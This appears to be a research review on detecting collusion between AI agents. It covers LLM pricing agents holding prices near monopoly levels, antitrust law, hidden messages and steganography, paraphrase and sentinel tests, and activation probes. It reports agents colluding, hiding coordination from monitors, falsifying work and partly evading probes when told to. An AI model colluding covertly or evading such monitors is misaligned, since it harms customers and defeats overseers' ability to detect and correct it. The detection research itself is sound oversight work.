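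The prompts should also be neutral. They shouldn't urge the agents to succeed at all costs, hint at a conspiracy or ask whether the situation is real. Investigators can ask a separate copy of the agent that question afterwards, though the copy's answer won't prove that the original agent considered it while working.

Finally, the agents need a harmless way to decline. The southern agent should be able to keep taking the better offer, report the proposal to a manager or end the conversation. Agents do use such options. The copies of Claude that could stop talking did so early, and in Vaid's experiments Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying a teammate's cheat. Without such an option, an agent that would have refused can only go along or stall, and stalling is easy to mistake for a failed attempt.

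## Can coordination that the transcript does not show be detected?

Agents can also coordinate while their messages look harmless, or without exchanging messages at all. Colosseum produced little evidence of such hidden collusion. Research on pricing gives better evidence that agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

### High prices without a word

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices for rival firms. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price, then learned both prices and their own sales and profit. Each could leave itself notes for the next round, but they could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nobody suggested that they cooperate or told them the rival was a machine.

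Customers in this simulated market choose between two similar products or buy nothing. If each unit costs 1 to supply and the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. When both firms charge 1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. This is the *Nash equilibrium*, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

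When both firms charge 1.92, each earns about 34 per round, compared with 22 at the competitive price. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, the firm that cut its price earns about 41 and the other about 20. High prices last only if neither firm undercuts the other, for instance because each expects the other to retaliate.

The main experiment used GPT-4 with two versions of the instructions. The first told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the first version, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Under the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions.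 Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

High prices alone don't show coordination, because a cautious agent might charge 1.79 whatever its rival did. But agents with the first version of the instructions charged less when their rival had the second version, so they were responding to the rival. They also tended to cut their prices after the rival did, but a cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 in the next round. That would do little to deter a rival that had worked out the pattern. Fish and colleagues estimated this response from ordinary play. Since they can restart a run from any round, they could test retaliation more directly by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the other responds.

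### Were the agents afraid of a price war?

Agents may try to avoid retaliation even if little of it happens. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of this in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether the plans affected the prices, the researchers also restarted each run from an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs.

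Deleting the other notes does not by itself explain this rise, because prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers deleted the same notes and inserted a sentence about undercutting the rival. The content of the inserted sentence therefore mattered. Fear of a price war probably explains only part of the high prices, though, since the rise of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

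In economic theory, impatience weakens this kind of coordination, because future retaliation matters less to a firm that wants its profit now. Yet when Fish and colleagues added a line to the second version saying that earlier profit is always preferable, the average price barely changed (1.685 instead of 1.689). A stricter instruction had more effect in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where high prices were harder to sustain when one agent valued future profits and the other maximised only its immediate profit.

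Reading the agents' reasoning is not a reliable way to detect coordination. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model that described its pricing process most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level.

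Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same difference between the two versions of the instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1, although prices were further from the monopoly level. Warning the agents in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the legal damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another seller that priced at random worked best.

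### Agreement and parallel conduct in law

Suppose suppliers A and B each let an agent set their prices, and the retailer sees both prices rise to the same level. To win a price-fixing case under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, the retailer would need to show an agreement. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals decision from the Third Circuit, describes this as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Matching prices alone (*parallel conduct*) don't establish an agreement, since each firm may be independently pursuing its own interest.

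The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007. Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson* explains that a plaintiff who alleges parallel conduct must also describe a context that suggests a preceding agreement. A later case concerned three makers of memory chips that slowed the growth of their production. Samsung moved first, and its two smaller competitors followed a month later. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, this suggested that the smaller companies were following the market leader, not that the three had agreed beforehand.

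Outsiders can rarely find direct evidence of a secret agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. They look for extra facts called *plus factors*, and the Third Circuit lists three: a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy.

Motive is weak evidence, because almost any seller would like higher prices. Conduct against a firm's own interest is more useful, for the same reason that it helps to test whether an agent keeps to a plan it would gain by abandoning. But this evidence can mislead too, because a firm that expects retaliation for a price cut can have a selfish reason to keep its price high without any agreement.

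In the Third Circuit case, hotel guests accuse casino hotels in Atlantic City of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. They allege that the hotels gave the software private data on prices and occupancy, and that its users charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. The hotels had previously kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement between the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit revived it in July 2026, ruling that the allegations could support a finding of collusion, but it did not find that the hotels had colluded. *Leaving Las Vegas* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that less than a year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas hotels.

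Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, discussed AI pricing in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. In one example, two competitors feed private data to the same model and follow its pricing recommendations. The antitrust analysis begins with whether each knew that its data would shape the other's recommended prices. In Glad's view, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it.

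The agents that Fish and colleagues studied shared no private data. If two merchants independently used agents like these, there might be no agreement for a court to find, even while their customers paid nearly the monopoly price. An experimenter could still change one price and rerun the market to show that the agents' prices depended on each other.

### The prisoners' problem

Agents that do exchange messages may hide part of what they communicate. Simmons posed the classic version of this, the *prisoners' problem*, in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they write to each other, so their messages must look ordinary while telling the partner something more. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) applies the idea to AI agents that communicate without other agents noticing.

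A warden who only reads the messages can't always detect hidden content, however clever the test. Any such test divides all possible messages into those it flags and those it passes. Suppose it flags 5% of ordinary messages. If no group of possible messages is more than 2 percentage points more common among messages with hidden content than among ordinary ones, the test will flag at most 7% of messages with hidden content. If the two kinds of message have exactly the same distribution, the test will flag 5% of both, so a flagged message will be no more likely than any other to have hidden content.

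In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin call a scheme perfectly secure if messages with hidden content have the same distribution as ordinary ones. The partner can still read the hidden content because it shares a secret with the sender that the warden lacks. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that modern generative models make such schemes increasingly practical, though they call current language models' ability to hide messages "nascent". The theory therefore shows that a test can't rule out hidden messages, but it doesn't show that agents commonly send them.

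### Comparing messages with normal writing

If a hidden message does change the distribution, an investigator can look for the difference, usually by collecting ordinary messages, measuring properties such as word frequencies, and checking whether the suspected messages depart from the normal pattern. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that agents could also hide information in the timing of their messages or in their use of tools, so the comparison may have to cover more than text. Hidden messages can come closer to normal behaviour only by carrying less information, but even a small amount may be enough to agree on a supplier.

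A long record helps, because small differences from ordinary writing are easier to detect over thousands of messages. It is harder to find messages that are known to be ordinary. Anwar and colleagues call this problem circular for language models' reasoning, since choosing innocent examples requires already knowing which ones hide something. Normal writing also varies from model to model. In the supplier case, an investigator could compare what the northern agent writes to its partner with what it writes to other agents about the same stock. A difference might still be innocent, because colleagues often develop shorthand.

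Asking another model whether the messages look suspicious has similar problems, because hidden content can look normal and strange text can be a harmless result of training. Facebook's drifted English looked like a secret code, but nobody showed that it was one.

### Rewording the messages

In the *paraphrase test*, another model rewords each message without changing its meaning, and the investigator checks whether the agents still work together as well as before. This test doesn't require a sample of ordinary messages.

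Suppose the retailer now has four suppliers, and only one of them, chosen at random each morning, can deliver that day. Only the northern agent knows which one, but the southern agent has to order from the same supplier. The southern agent picks correctly on 25% of days without any messages, which is the rate expected by chance, and on 85% of days with the northern agent's messages.

The investigator then reruns 100 of those days with paraphrased messages. If the southern agent still picks correctly on about 85% of them, the plain meaning carries the information, but if its accuracy falls to 25%, the wording does. A result of 55% would mean that paraphrasing preserved about half the benefit of the messages. With 100 days, sampling error alone can move the 85% figure by about 7 points in either direction.

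The 25% baseline holds only if the four suppliers are equally likely to be the right choice, so the investigator should check it by rerunning the same days without messages.

A fall to 25% can be a false alarm, because the paraphrase may have dropped a supplier's name, garbled a quantity, or replaced an honest abbreviation that the southern agent knew. Someone has to check that the paraphrase kept the meaning, and automatic checks are imperfect. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026), the model that checked paraphrases recognised only 81% of test pairs that had the same meaning.

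A score that stays at 85% doesn't rule out hidden coordination either. Two agents can give an ordinary statement a private meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Some information hidden in the wording can also survive. Denamganaï cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited the schemes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is very little, but choosing one of four suppliers takes only 2 bits. If the messages never seem to mention a supplier and the southern agent still picks correctly, the investigator should ask whether anyone else could do the same.

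### Does the message help its partner more than an outsider?

Anwar and colleagues turn that question into a measurement. They compare the intended receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. Each does a task with the message and without it. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between their improvements:

gap = (receiver's score with message − without) − (sentinel's score with message − without)

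In the supplier example, the southern agent improves from 25% to 85%, a gain of 60 points. If a sentinel improves from 25% to 40%, it gains 15 points, which leaves a gap of 45. Three quarters of the message's benefit is then available only to the intended receiver. If the sentinel also reaches 85%, the gap is zero and anyone can read the message.

The researchers tested the measure on models they had trained to reason in private codewords. When the sentinel had no such training, 92% of the benefit was available only to the receiver. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero. Giving the sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because it worked out more of the codewords.

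A message can convey more than it states even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, the applicant's nationality determined the right decision on a loan application, and a model learned to write summaries that pointed to that decision without mentioning nationality. An untrained model predicted the decisions from these summaries as accurately as the trained one (88% for both), so a capable reader didn't need training to use the unstated information.

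The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel, and also on the choice of task. A weak sentinel may fail to use an open message, which produces a false alarm, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several. In one experiment, a sentinel could use partly disguised reasoning to answer a question, but it was much worse at telling whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Likewise, an investigator who tests only for supplier choices could miss a secret about prices. The measure also misses anything the receiver acts on only after the test ends, and a receiver that suspects an audit may not behave as usual.

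Denamganaï combines the outsider with the paraphrase test and looks at what agents do in their ordinary work, so the investigator doesn't need a separate task with known answers. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model. It gets the partner's role and the public history, but not its private instructions or notes. Both agents receive the original message and a paraphrase, several times each. For each agent, the investigator calculates how far its actions shift:

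shift = ½ Σ | p(action after original) − p(action after paraphrase) |

If the partner lowers its price in 80% of reruns with the original message and 20% with the paraphrase, and otherwise keeps it, its shift is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price half the time in both cases, its shift is 0. The difference, 0.6, suggests that the wording carried private information to the partner. Denamganaï averages this difference over many turns and subtracts the shift between two sets of replies to the same message, since a model's answers vary even when the message is the same.

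The experiment simulated a market with three sellers and three buyers, with ten runs of each condition. In some conditions, two of the sellers shared a private code, carried in the wording of one seller's messages. A separate model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Condition | Partner's shift minus outsider's | Markets flagged by the reader |
|---|---|---|
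| No instruction to collude | −0.015 | 9 of 10 |
| Pair rewarded for joint profit, neutral messages | −0.012 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, intention stated openly | −0.100 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and private code | 0.590 | 6 of 10 |
| Private code and stated intention | 0.480 when they agreed, 0.525 when they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

The shift separates the conditions with a code from those without one, but the reader does not. Some of the reader's nine alarms in the first condition may be correct, though. It raised them because sellers were openly discussing price floors, which is collusive talk even if nobody had asked for it. When the reader was given only the messages of the seller that used the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. It could not have detected the code from those messages, because they came from the same script with and without it.

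The test detected a partner following a code that the researcher had scripted, so the result isn't evidence that agents would invent one. It also covers only one market and one model. The test found nothing when the pair shared a reward and exchanged only neutral messages. Coordination like that, or like the pricing agents', doesn't depend on hidden wording, so an investigator has to look for it by changing prices or incentives, or by examining the agents' activations.

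Using the outsider's score as well as the paraphrase test makes the supplier results easier to interpret:

| Partner, original message | Partner, paraphrase | Outsider, original message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 85% | The plain meaning names the supplier |
| 85% | 25% | 25% | The wording tells the partner something private |
| 85% | 85% | 25% | The meaning tells the partner something private |
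| 85% | 25% | 85% | The paraphrase removed information that anyone could read |

In the third case, the paraphrase changes nothing for either agent, so Denamganaï's measure would be close to zero, while the steganographic gap would be 60 points. This case can also be innocent, since a message like "Same as last time" is useless to an outsider that doesn't know what happened last time. Denamganaï suggests testing a second outsider that has a summary of the pair's past exchanges. If that outsider does as well as the partner, ordinary shared history is the likely explanation.

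These tests require the partner's logged prompts and a working copy of its model. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no working copy of the model for most of the agents. Operators who want to check for hidden coordination after an incident need to keep both the prompts and the model.

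## Can a model's activations show whether it has decided to coordinate?

Suppose the northern and southern agents have privately agreed to use supplier B, and the northern agent then writes in the retailer's shared log, "A's delivery times worry me." An agent that had agreed to nothing could write the same sentence. But a company that runs its own models can also record their activations. If those activations reflect the agreement, a probe might distinguish an agent that had made one from an agent that hadn't.

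Researchers have built probes for collusion, and some score almost perfectly. The most thorough test so far suggests that these probes mostly detect an instruction to collude and are much worse at detecting whether the agent decided to follow it.

### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces thousands of activations for every token. To train a probe, researchers collect two kinds of examples, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit a formula that uses them to tell the two kinds apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that tell the model to pretend to be either an "honest" or a "deceptive" person making statements about the world. In both cases, the model's reply starts with "The blue whale is the..."

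Researchers usually rescale each activation so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The probe's score is then a weighted sum:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is a rescaled activation. Each w is a weight, which training sets so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. If a model had only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 and rescaled values of 1.5 and −0.5 as the northern agent wrote its message, the score would be 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

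The training uses any difference between the two sets of examples, intended or not. The whale prompts differ mainly in one word, so a probe could do well just by detecting that word.

### AUROC, recall and false alarms

Researchers usually report a probe's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Suppose two colluding agents score 5 and 2, and three innocent agents score 3, 1 and 0. The colluding agent scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that every innocent case scores higher than every colluding one.

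To raise an alarm, an operator also has to choose a threshold. *Recall* is the share of colluding cases that score above it, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that do. In the example, a threshold of 4 gives 50% recall and no false alarms. A threshold of 1.5 catches both colluders but flags one of the three innocent agents.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The probe used GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model reread Gemini's records, so it detected signs of falsification in the records, not Gemini's intentions.

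### Does the model believe the part it plays?

Probes built to detect deception in single models can also react to honest text about deception. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, describe this problem in the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025, which detect lies with few false alarms. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, sets out tests of whether such probes detect an intent to deceive or only false statements. In these tests the model is, for example, sarcastic or playing someone who knows very little, so it may say false things but is clearly not trying to fool anyone. An agent on Moltbook playing a conspirator would pose a similar problem.

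The choice of training examples explains part of the problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, then compared the characters' false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant. With Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false answers followed a prompt describing a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

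Many probes also failed to separate truth from obedience to the prompt. If a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On examples like this, all but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe to ignore obedience by including cases where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

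Probes that separate true statements from false ones can give some idea of whether a model believes its character's claims. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". The model identified itself as the character in every test, but its activations still mostly marked the character's mistaken beliefs as false. Training on 300 answers in character moved these beliefs only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

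The result differed for a model with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. Its activations moved 0.28 of the way towards "true" for false claims such as denials of historical atrocities. When challenged, it defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on answers given in character.

Activations can therefore help to show whether a model believes what it says or is playing a part. But "Let us both order from supplier B" expresses a plan rather than a belief, so it is neither true nor false. A truth probe might show whether the northern agent believes its own claim that B has offered a secret discount, which is different from showing whether it will buy from B.

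### One score for each agent and one for the group

Rose, Cullen and colleagues extended probes from single models to groups in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. In their benchmark, NARCBench, they train probes on committees of four agents that discuss a case and then vote. One committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. Two of its members are told to favour the patient with the weaker medical claim because the hospital's largest donor wants this. They plan in private before the public discussion. Of 50 such attempts, the researchers kept the 36 in which both agents voted as planned and their messages showed coordination.

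HELIOS, a detection framework, gives each agent a probe score. One method of combining the scores takes the highest in the group. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0, the highest score is 3 and the difference is 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5. If they score 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so that only one agent stands out, the highest is still 3 but the difference falls to 1.5. A third method doesn't use the scores and instead measures how similar the agents' activations are. No method did best on every task.

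On committee cases from subject areas left out of the training, the best method on each of the four models had an AUROC of 1.00. The same probes were then tested on a blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly share the card count through their table talk. One pair agreed that a question would mean a bad count, a plain statement a neutral one and an enthusiastic remark a good one. The best method on each model separated these games from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet 5, reading the table talk with the committee cases as examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding games without a false alarm. When given examples of card counting, it caught all 20.

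On six other kinds of task, such as approving code with a planted flaw or slanting a news story, the best method scored between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, it caught 38% of attempts when the false-alarm rate was 1%.

The blackjack result doesn't show that the probes detected successful coordination. The player receiving the signals matched its bets closely to the count (a correlation above 0.5) in only 11 of the 20 games, and in a few the correlation was zero or negative. Since the probes were near-perfect, they must have flagged nearly all of the other nine games too. They may have detected the attempt to coordinate, or only the instructions to collude, which two players had in every colluding game and nobody had in the honest games.

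Rose and colleagues checked for accidental patterns in their data by training a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, which it could not do. But no honest agent had a brief, so this check can't show whether the probes respond to the presence of a brief.

The researchers also tested the probes on behaviour nobody had requested. Pairs of Qwen3 agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough text for a proper check. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive because at least one agent accepted work it could not verify. The agents mentioned coordination in only 2 of these rounds when they justified or reflected on their verdicts. The best method separated the collusive rounds from the rest with an AUROC of 0.728, and three of the five methods did no better than chance.

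The low score may be due as much to the labels as to the probes. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have judged badly, in which case many of the 229 rounds contained no collusion to detect. The researchers also imitated the message board from the Hugging Face incident, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others, too few for a useful test.

### Agents that had the brief and refused

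A committee member that hears of the donor's request may agree to it, refuse, or agree and then do nothing. The published probe was trained only on members that agreed and acted, and on members that had not heard of the request. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added members that refused.

They reran NARCBench's 50 cases with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, in committees of three to eight agents. Colluders received the brief and an invitation to plan in private. Refusers received the same text plus a note saying they had decided not to go along, and nearly all their private replies were refusals. Other agents coordinated in private for an honest reason, such as making sure the committee examined all the evidence.

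The published method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The researchers then trained a better probe, with refusers and honest coordinators among the innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but it could have been detecting the refusers' note. To test this, they removed the brief and the private messages from each agent's text and had the model reprocess the agent's public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with a code-review task and two other models, it fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the brief seems to account for most but not all of the score.

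Part of the fall might come from testing the probe on text unlike its training data. Another comparison avoids this problem. Some agents with the collusion brief made no private deal and did not vote for the target option the brief told them to support. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe still flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% when agents acted on the brief. An operator who treated an alarm as proof that agents had decided to collude would often be wrong.

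### Agents that chose for themselves

The refusers in that experiment had not really decided anything, because the note stated their decision for them. In another version, every agent received the brief and a sentence saying the choice was its own. By a loose count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't distinguish the groups by the brief, since both had it.

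| AUROC | Published method | Better-trained probe | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full text | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, brief and private messages removed | not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers that joined and that refused | not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |

With the private material removed, the probe's 0.73 supports a narrower claim than Mohsin and Rahman's conclusion that the agent's decision is in the activations. Agents that join a plot apparently write a little differently in public, and the probe detects this better than chance. A language model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so without the private material, its activations contain no separate record of what the agent decided. Whatever the probe still detects must come from the public discussion.

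The 0.98 result has a different weakness. The agent's text still included its own private messages, where it had usually written whether it would join, so the probe may be detecting an agreement the agent has already written where the monitor can't see it. The probe's most frequent false alarms came from honest coordinators, and Mohsin and Rahman think it detects "agrees in private" more than secret intent. That would still be useful to an operator who can't read the private channel.

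To check whether the model uses the pattern a probe detects, the researchers erased that pattern from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. The success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern made little difference (43%). But adding the pattern to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The pattern seems to help agents carry out collusion but not to make them choose it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly found that what reveals deception in a single model can differ from what controls it.

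### Scores taken after the vote, and silent colluders

Mohsin and Rahman identify two other reasons why collusion probes have looked better than they are. One is that researchers scored committees after the vote. An attempt counts as successful only if every colluder votes for the target, so the votes reveal the answer. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the target has an AUROC of 0.990 without using a probe. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing, and the AUROC of language models judging the transcript falls from 0.97 to 0.67.

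The other reason is that researchers compared probes with monitors that had very little to read. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman estimated how well any reader of the agents' public positions could do by labelling the option each message supported and giving all the labels to a classifier. It caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the better-trained probe caught 86%. The probe had indirect access to the brief and the text monitors did not, so the gap doesn't show that the monitors read badly.

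It is also unclear how much collusion the silent attempts involved. They made up about 570 of the 1,000 attempts but only about 80 of the 412 successes. In many of them, the agents may have planned to collude without acting on the plan. The probe flagged 77% of the silent attempts, which helps an operator looking for plans but doesn't show that the agents were carrying them out.

### A goal trained into the model

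In these experiments, the goal of colluding came from text the agent had read. Mohsin and Rahman also trained the goal into the model itself. They trained one copy on the replies of agents that had colluded, with the brief deleted, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. They gave both copies ten new cases in which no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the honest copy never did.

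The better-trained probe was trained only on agents with instructions in their prompts, yet it separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well (0.991) on messages that the colluding copies wrote before any of them argued for the target in public. So it can't be detecting only the words of a brief. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active goal to collude that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. This would explain why it also flags agents that have the brief but never act on it. But they have not tested the idea directly, and the copies' training may have left some other trace, such as a way of writing.

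The probe would also have been hard to use as an alarm here. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the earlier experiments, it flagged every group with colluding copies, but also 21% of the groups with honest copies and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

Other kinds of training may hide a harmful goal from a probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a knowingly deceptive model with one trained to believe in its harmful goal. A probe detected the deceptive model 96% of the time but could not reliably tell the believer from an ordinary model. A deception probe might likewise miss an agent that sincerely considered price-fixing good for everyone.

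### Broken promises and failed ones

If the northern agent promised to order from B and the log shows no order, the retailer would like to know whether the agent changed its mind or something stopped it. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) created both situations in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between copies of Gemma-3-12B. The software reversed each choice with 10% probability, so an agent that had promised to cooperate could defect either because it chose to or because the software reversed its choice.

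The researchers examined 1,261 rounds in which agents instructed to deceive had promised to cooperate. In 25 of these, the agent chose to cooperate but the software reversed its choice. A probe separated these 25 from the deliberate lies with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier based on the words of the messages scored 0.65, and one based on the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance.

The probe used activations from the moment when the agent declared its choice, which makes the perfect score less surprising. A network about to write "defect" must represent that choice somehow, and a log of the choices before the software altered them would give the same information. It would be harder to detect the choice while the agent was still writing its promise, and testing this would require many more than 25 sincere cases.

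The retailer could run such a test by recording the northern agent's activations each time it writes "let us both order from supplier B", then checking whether it placed the order or tried to. The prompt would have to be the same every day, and the agent would have to fail to try fairly often on days when nothing prevented the order. A probe trained on some of these days and tested on the others could not rely on differences in the agent's brief or on the order itself.

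*Telling FIBS* (2026) also uses a model's behaviour to label its examples. It keeps only exam questions that a model answers the same way in all ten runs, then adds a hint that makes the model change its answer. The researchers know from the earlier runs that the new answer contradicts what the model believes, even though the transcript doesn't reveal this.

### Nine catches and a hundred false alarms

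The best version of Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice probe catches 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose a company runs it on 10,000 discussions, 20 of which contain an attempt to collude. It will catch 9 attempts (0.45 × 20) and raise about 100 false alarms (0.01 × 9,980), so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = rp / [ rp + f(1 − p) ]

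where p is the share of discussions that contain an attempt, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate.

At a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms, recall falls to 24%, so the company catches about 5 attempts, misses 15, and gets 10 false alarms. The probe is far more useful when collusion is common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 discussions contained an attempt, the probe would catch 900 of them at the original threshold, with 80 false alarms. A probe like this is better suited to sorting records after an incident than to monitoring ordinary work.

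The false-alarm rate can also rise when the task changes. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their better-trained probe between the committee and code-review tasks, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4%, the company would get about 400 false alarms. Recall can fall if agents know about the probe. Warning them that a monitor was reading their activations reduced recall from 87% to 71%, and also telling the colluders to evade it reduced recall to 55%.

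Watching the same agents for longer might help. Rose and colleagues describe a method that starts each group at a value of 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after every discussion. The operator must choose the factors so that they average no more than 1 when nobody colludes. An innocent group then has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the operator watches. If an alarm goes off at 100 and every colluding discussion doubles the value, the group would be caught after the seventh (2⁷ = 128). The researchers leave large-scale tests to future work, and the method would do little against a group that colludes only once.

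Most of these collusion results come from open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, in staged discussions that last a few rounds. A company that uses another company's models through an API usually can't record their activations, so only the provider could run the probes.

The biggest gap concerns collusion that agents develop by themselves. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published records of such collusion. The records came from the research that also supplied Rose and colleagues' set-up for checking work. The probe did no better than chance (0.50), while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because the agents had discussed the collusion openly in their channel. Rose and colleagues found almost no such talk in the agents' verdicts and reflections. The messages agents send each other may therefore be better evidence of collusion than the explanations they give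 afterwards.
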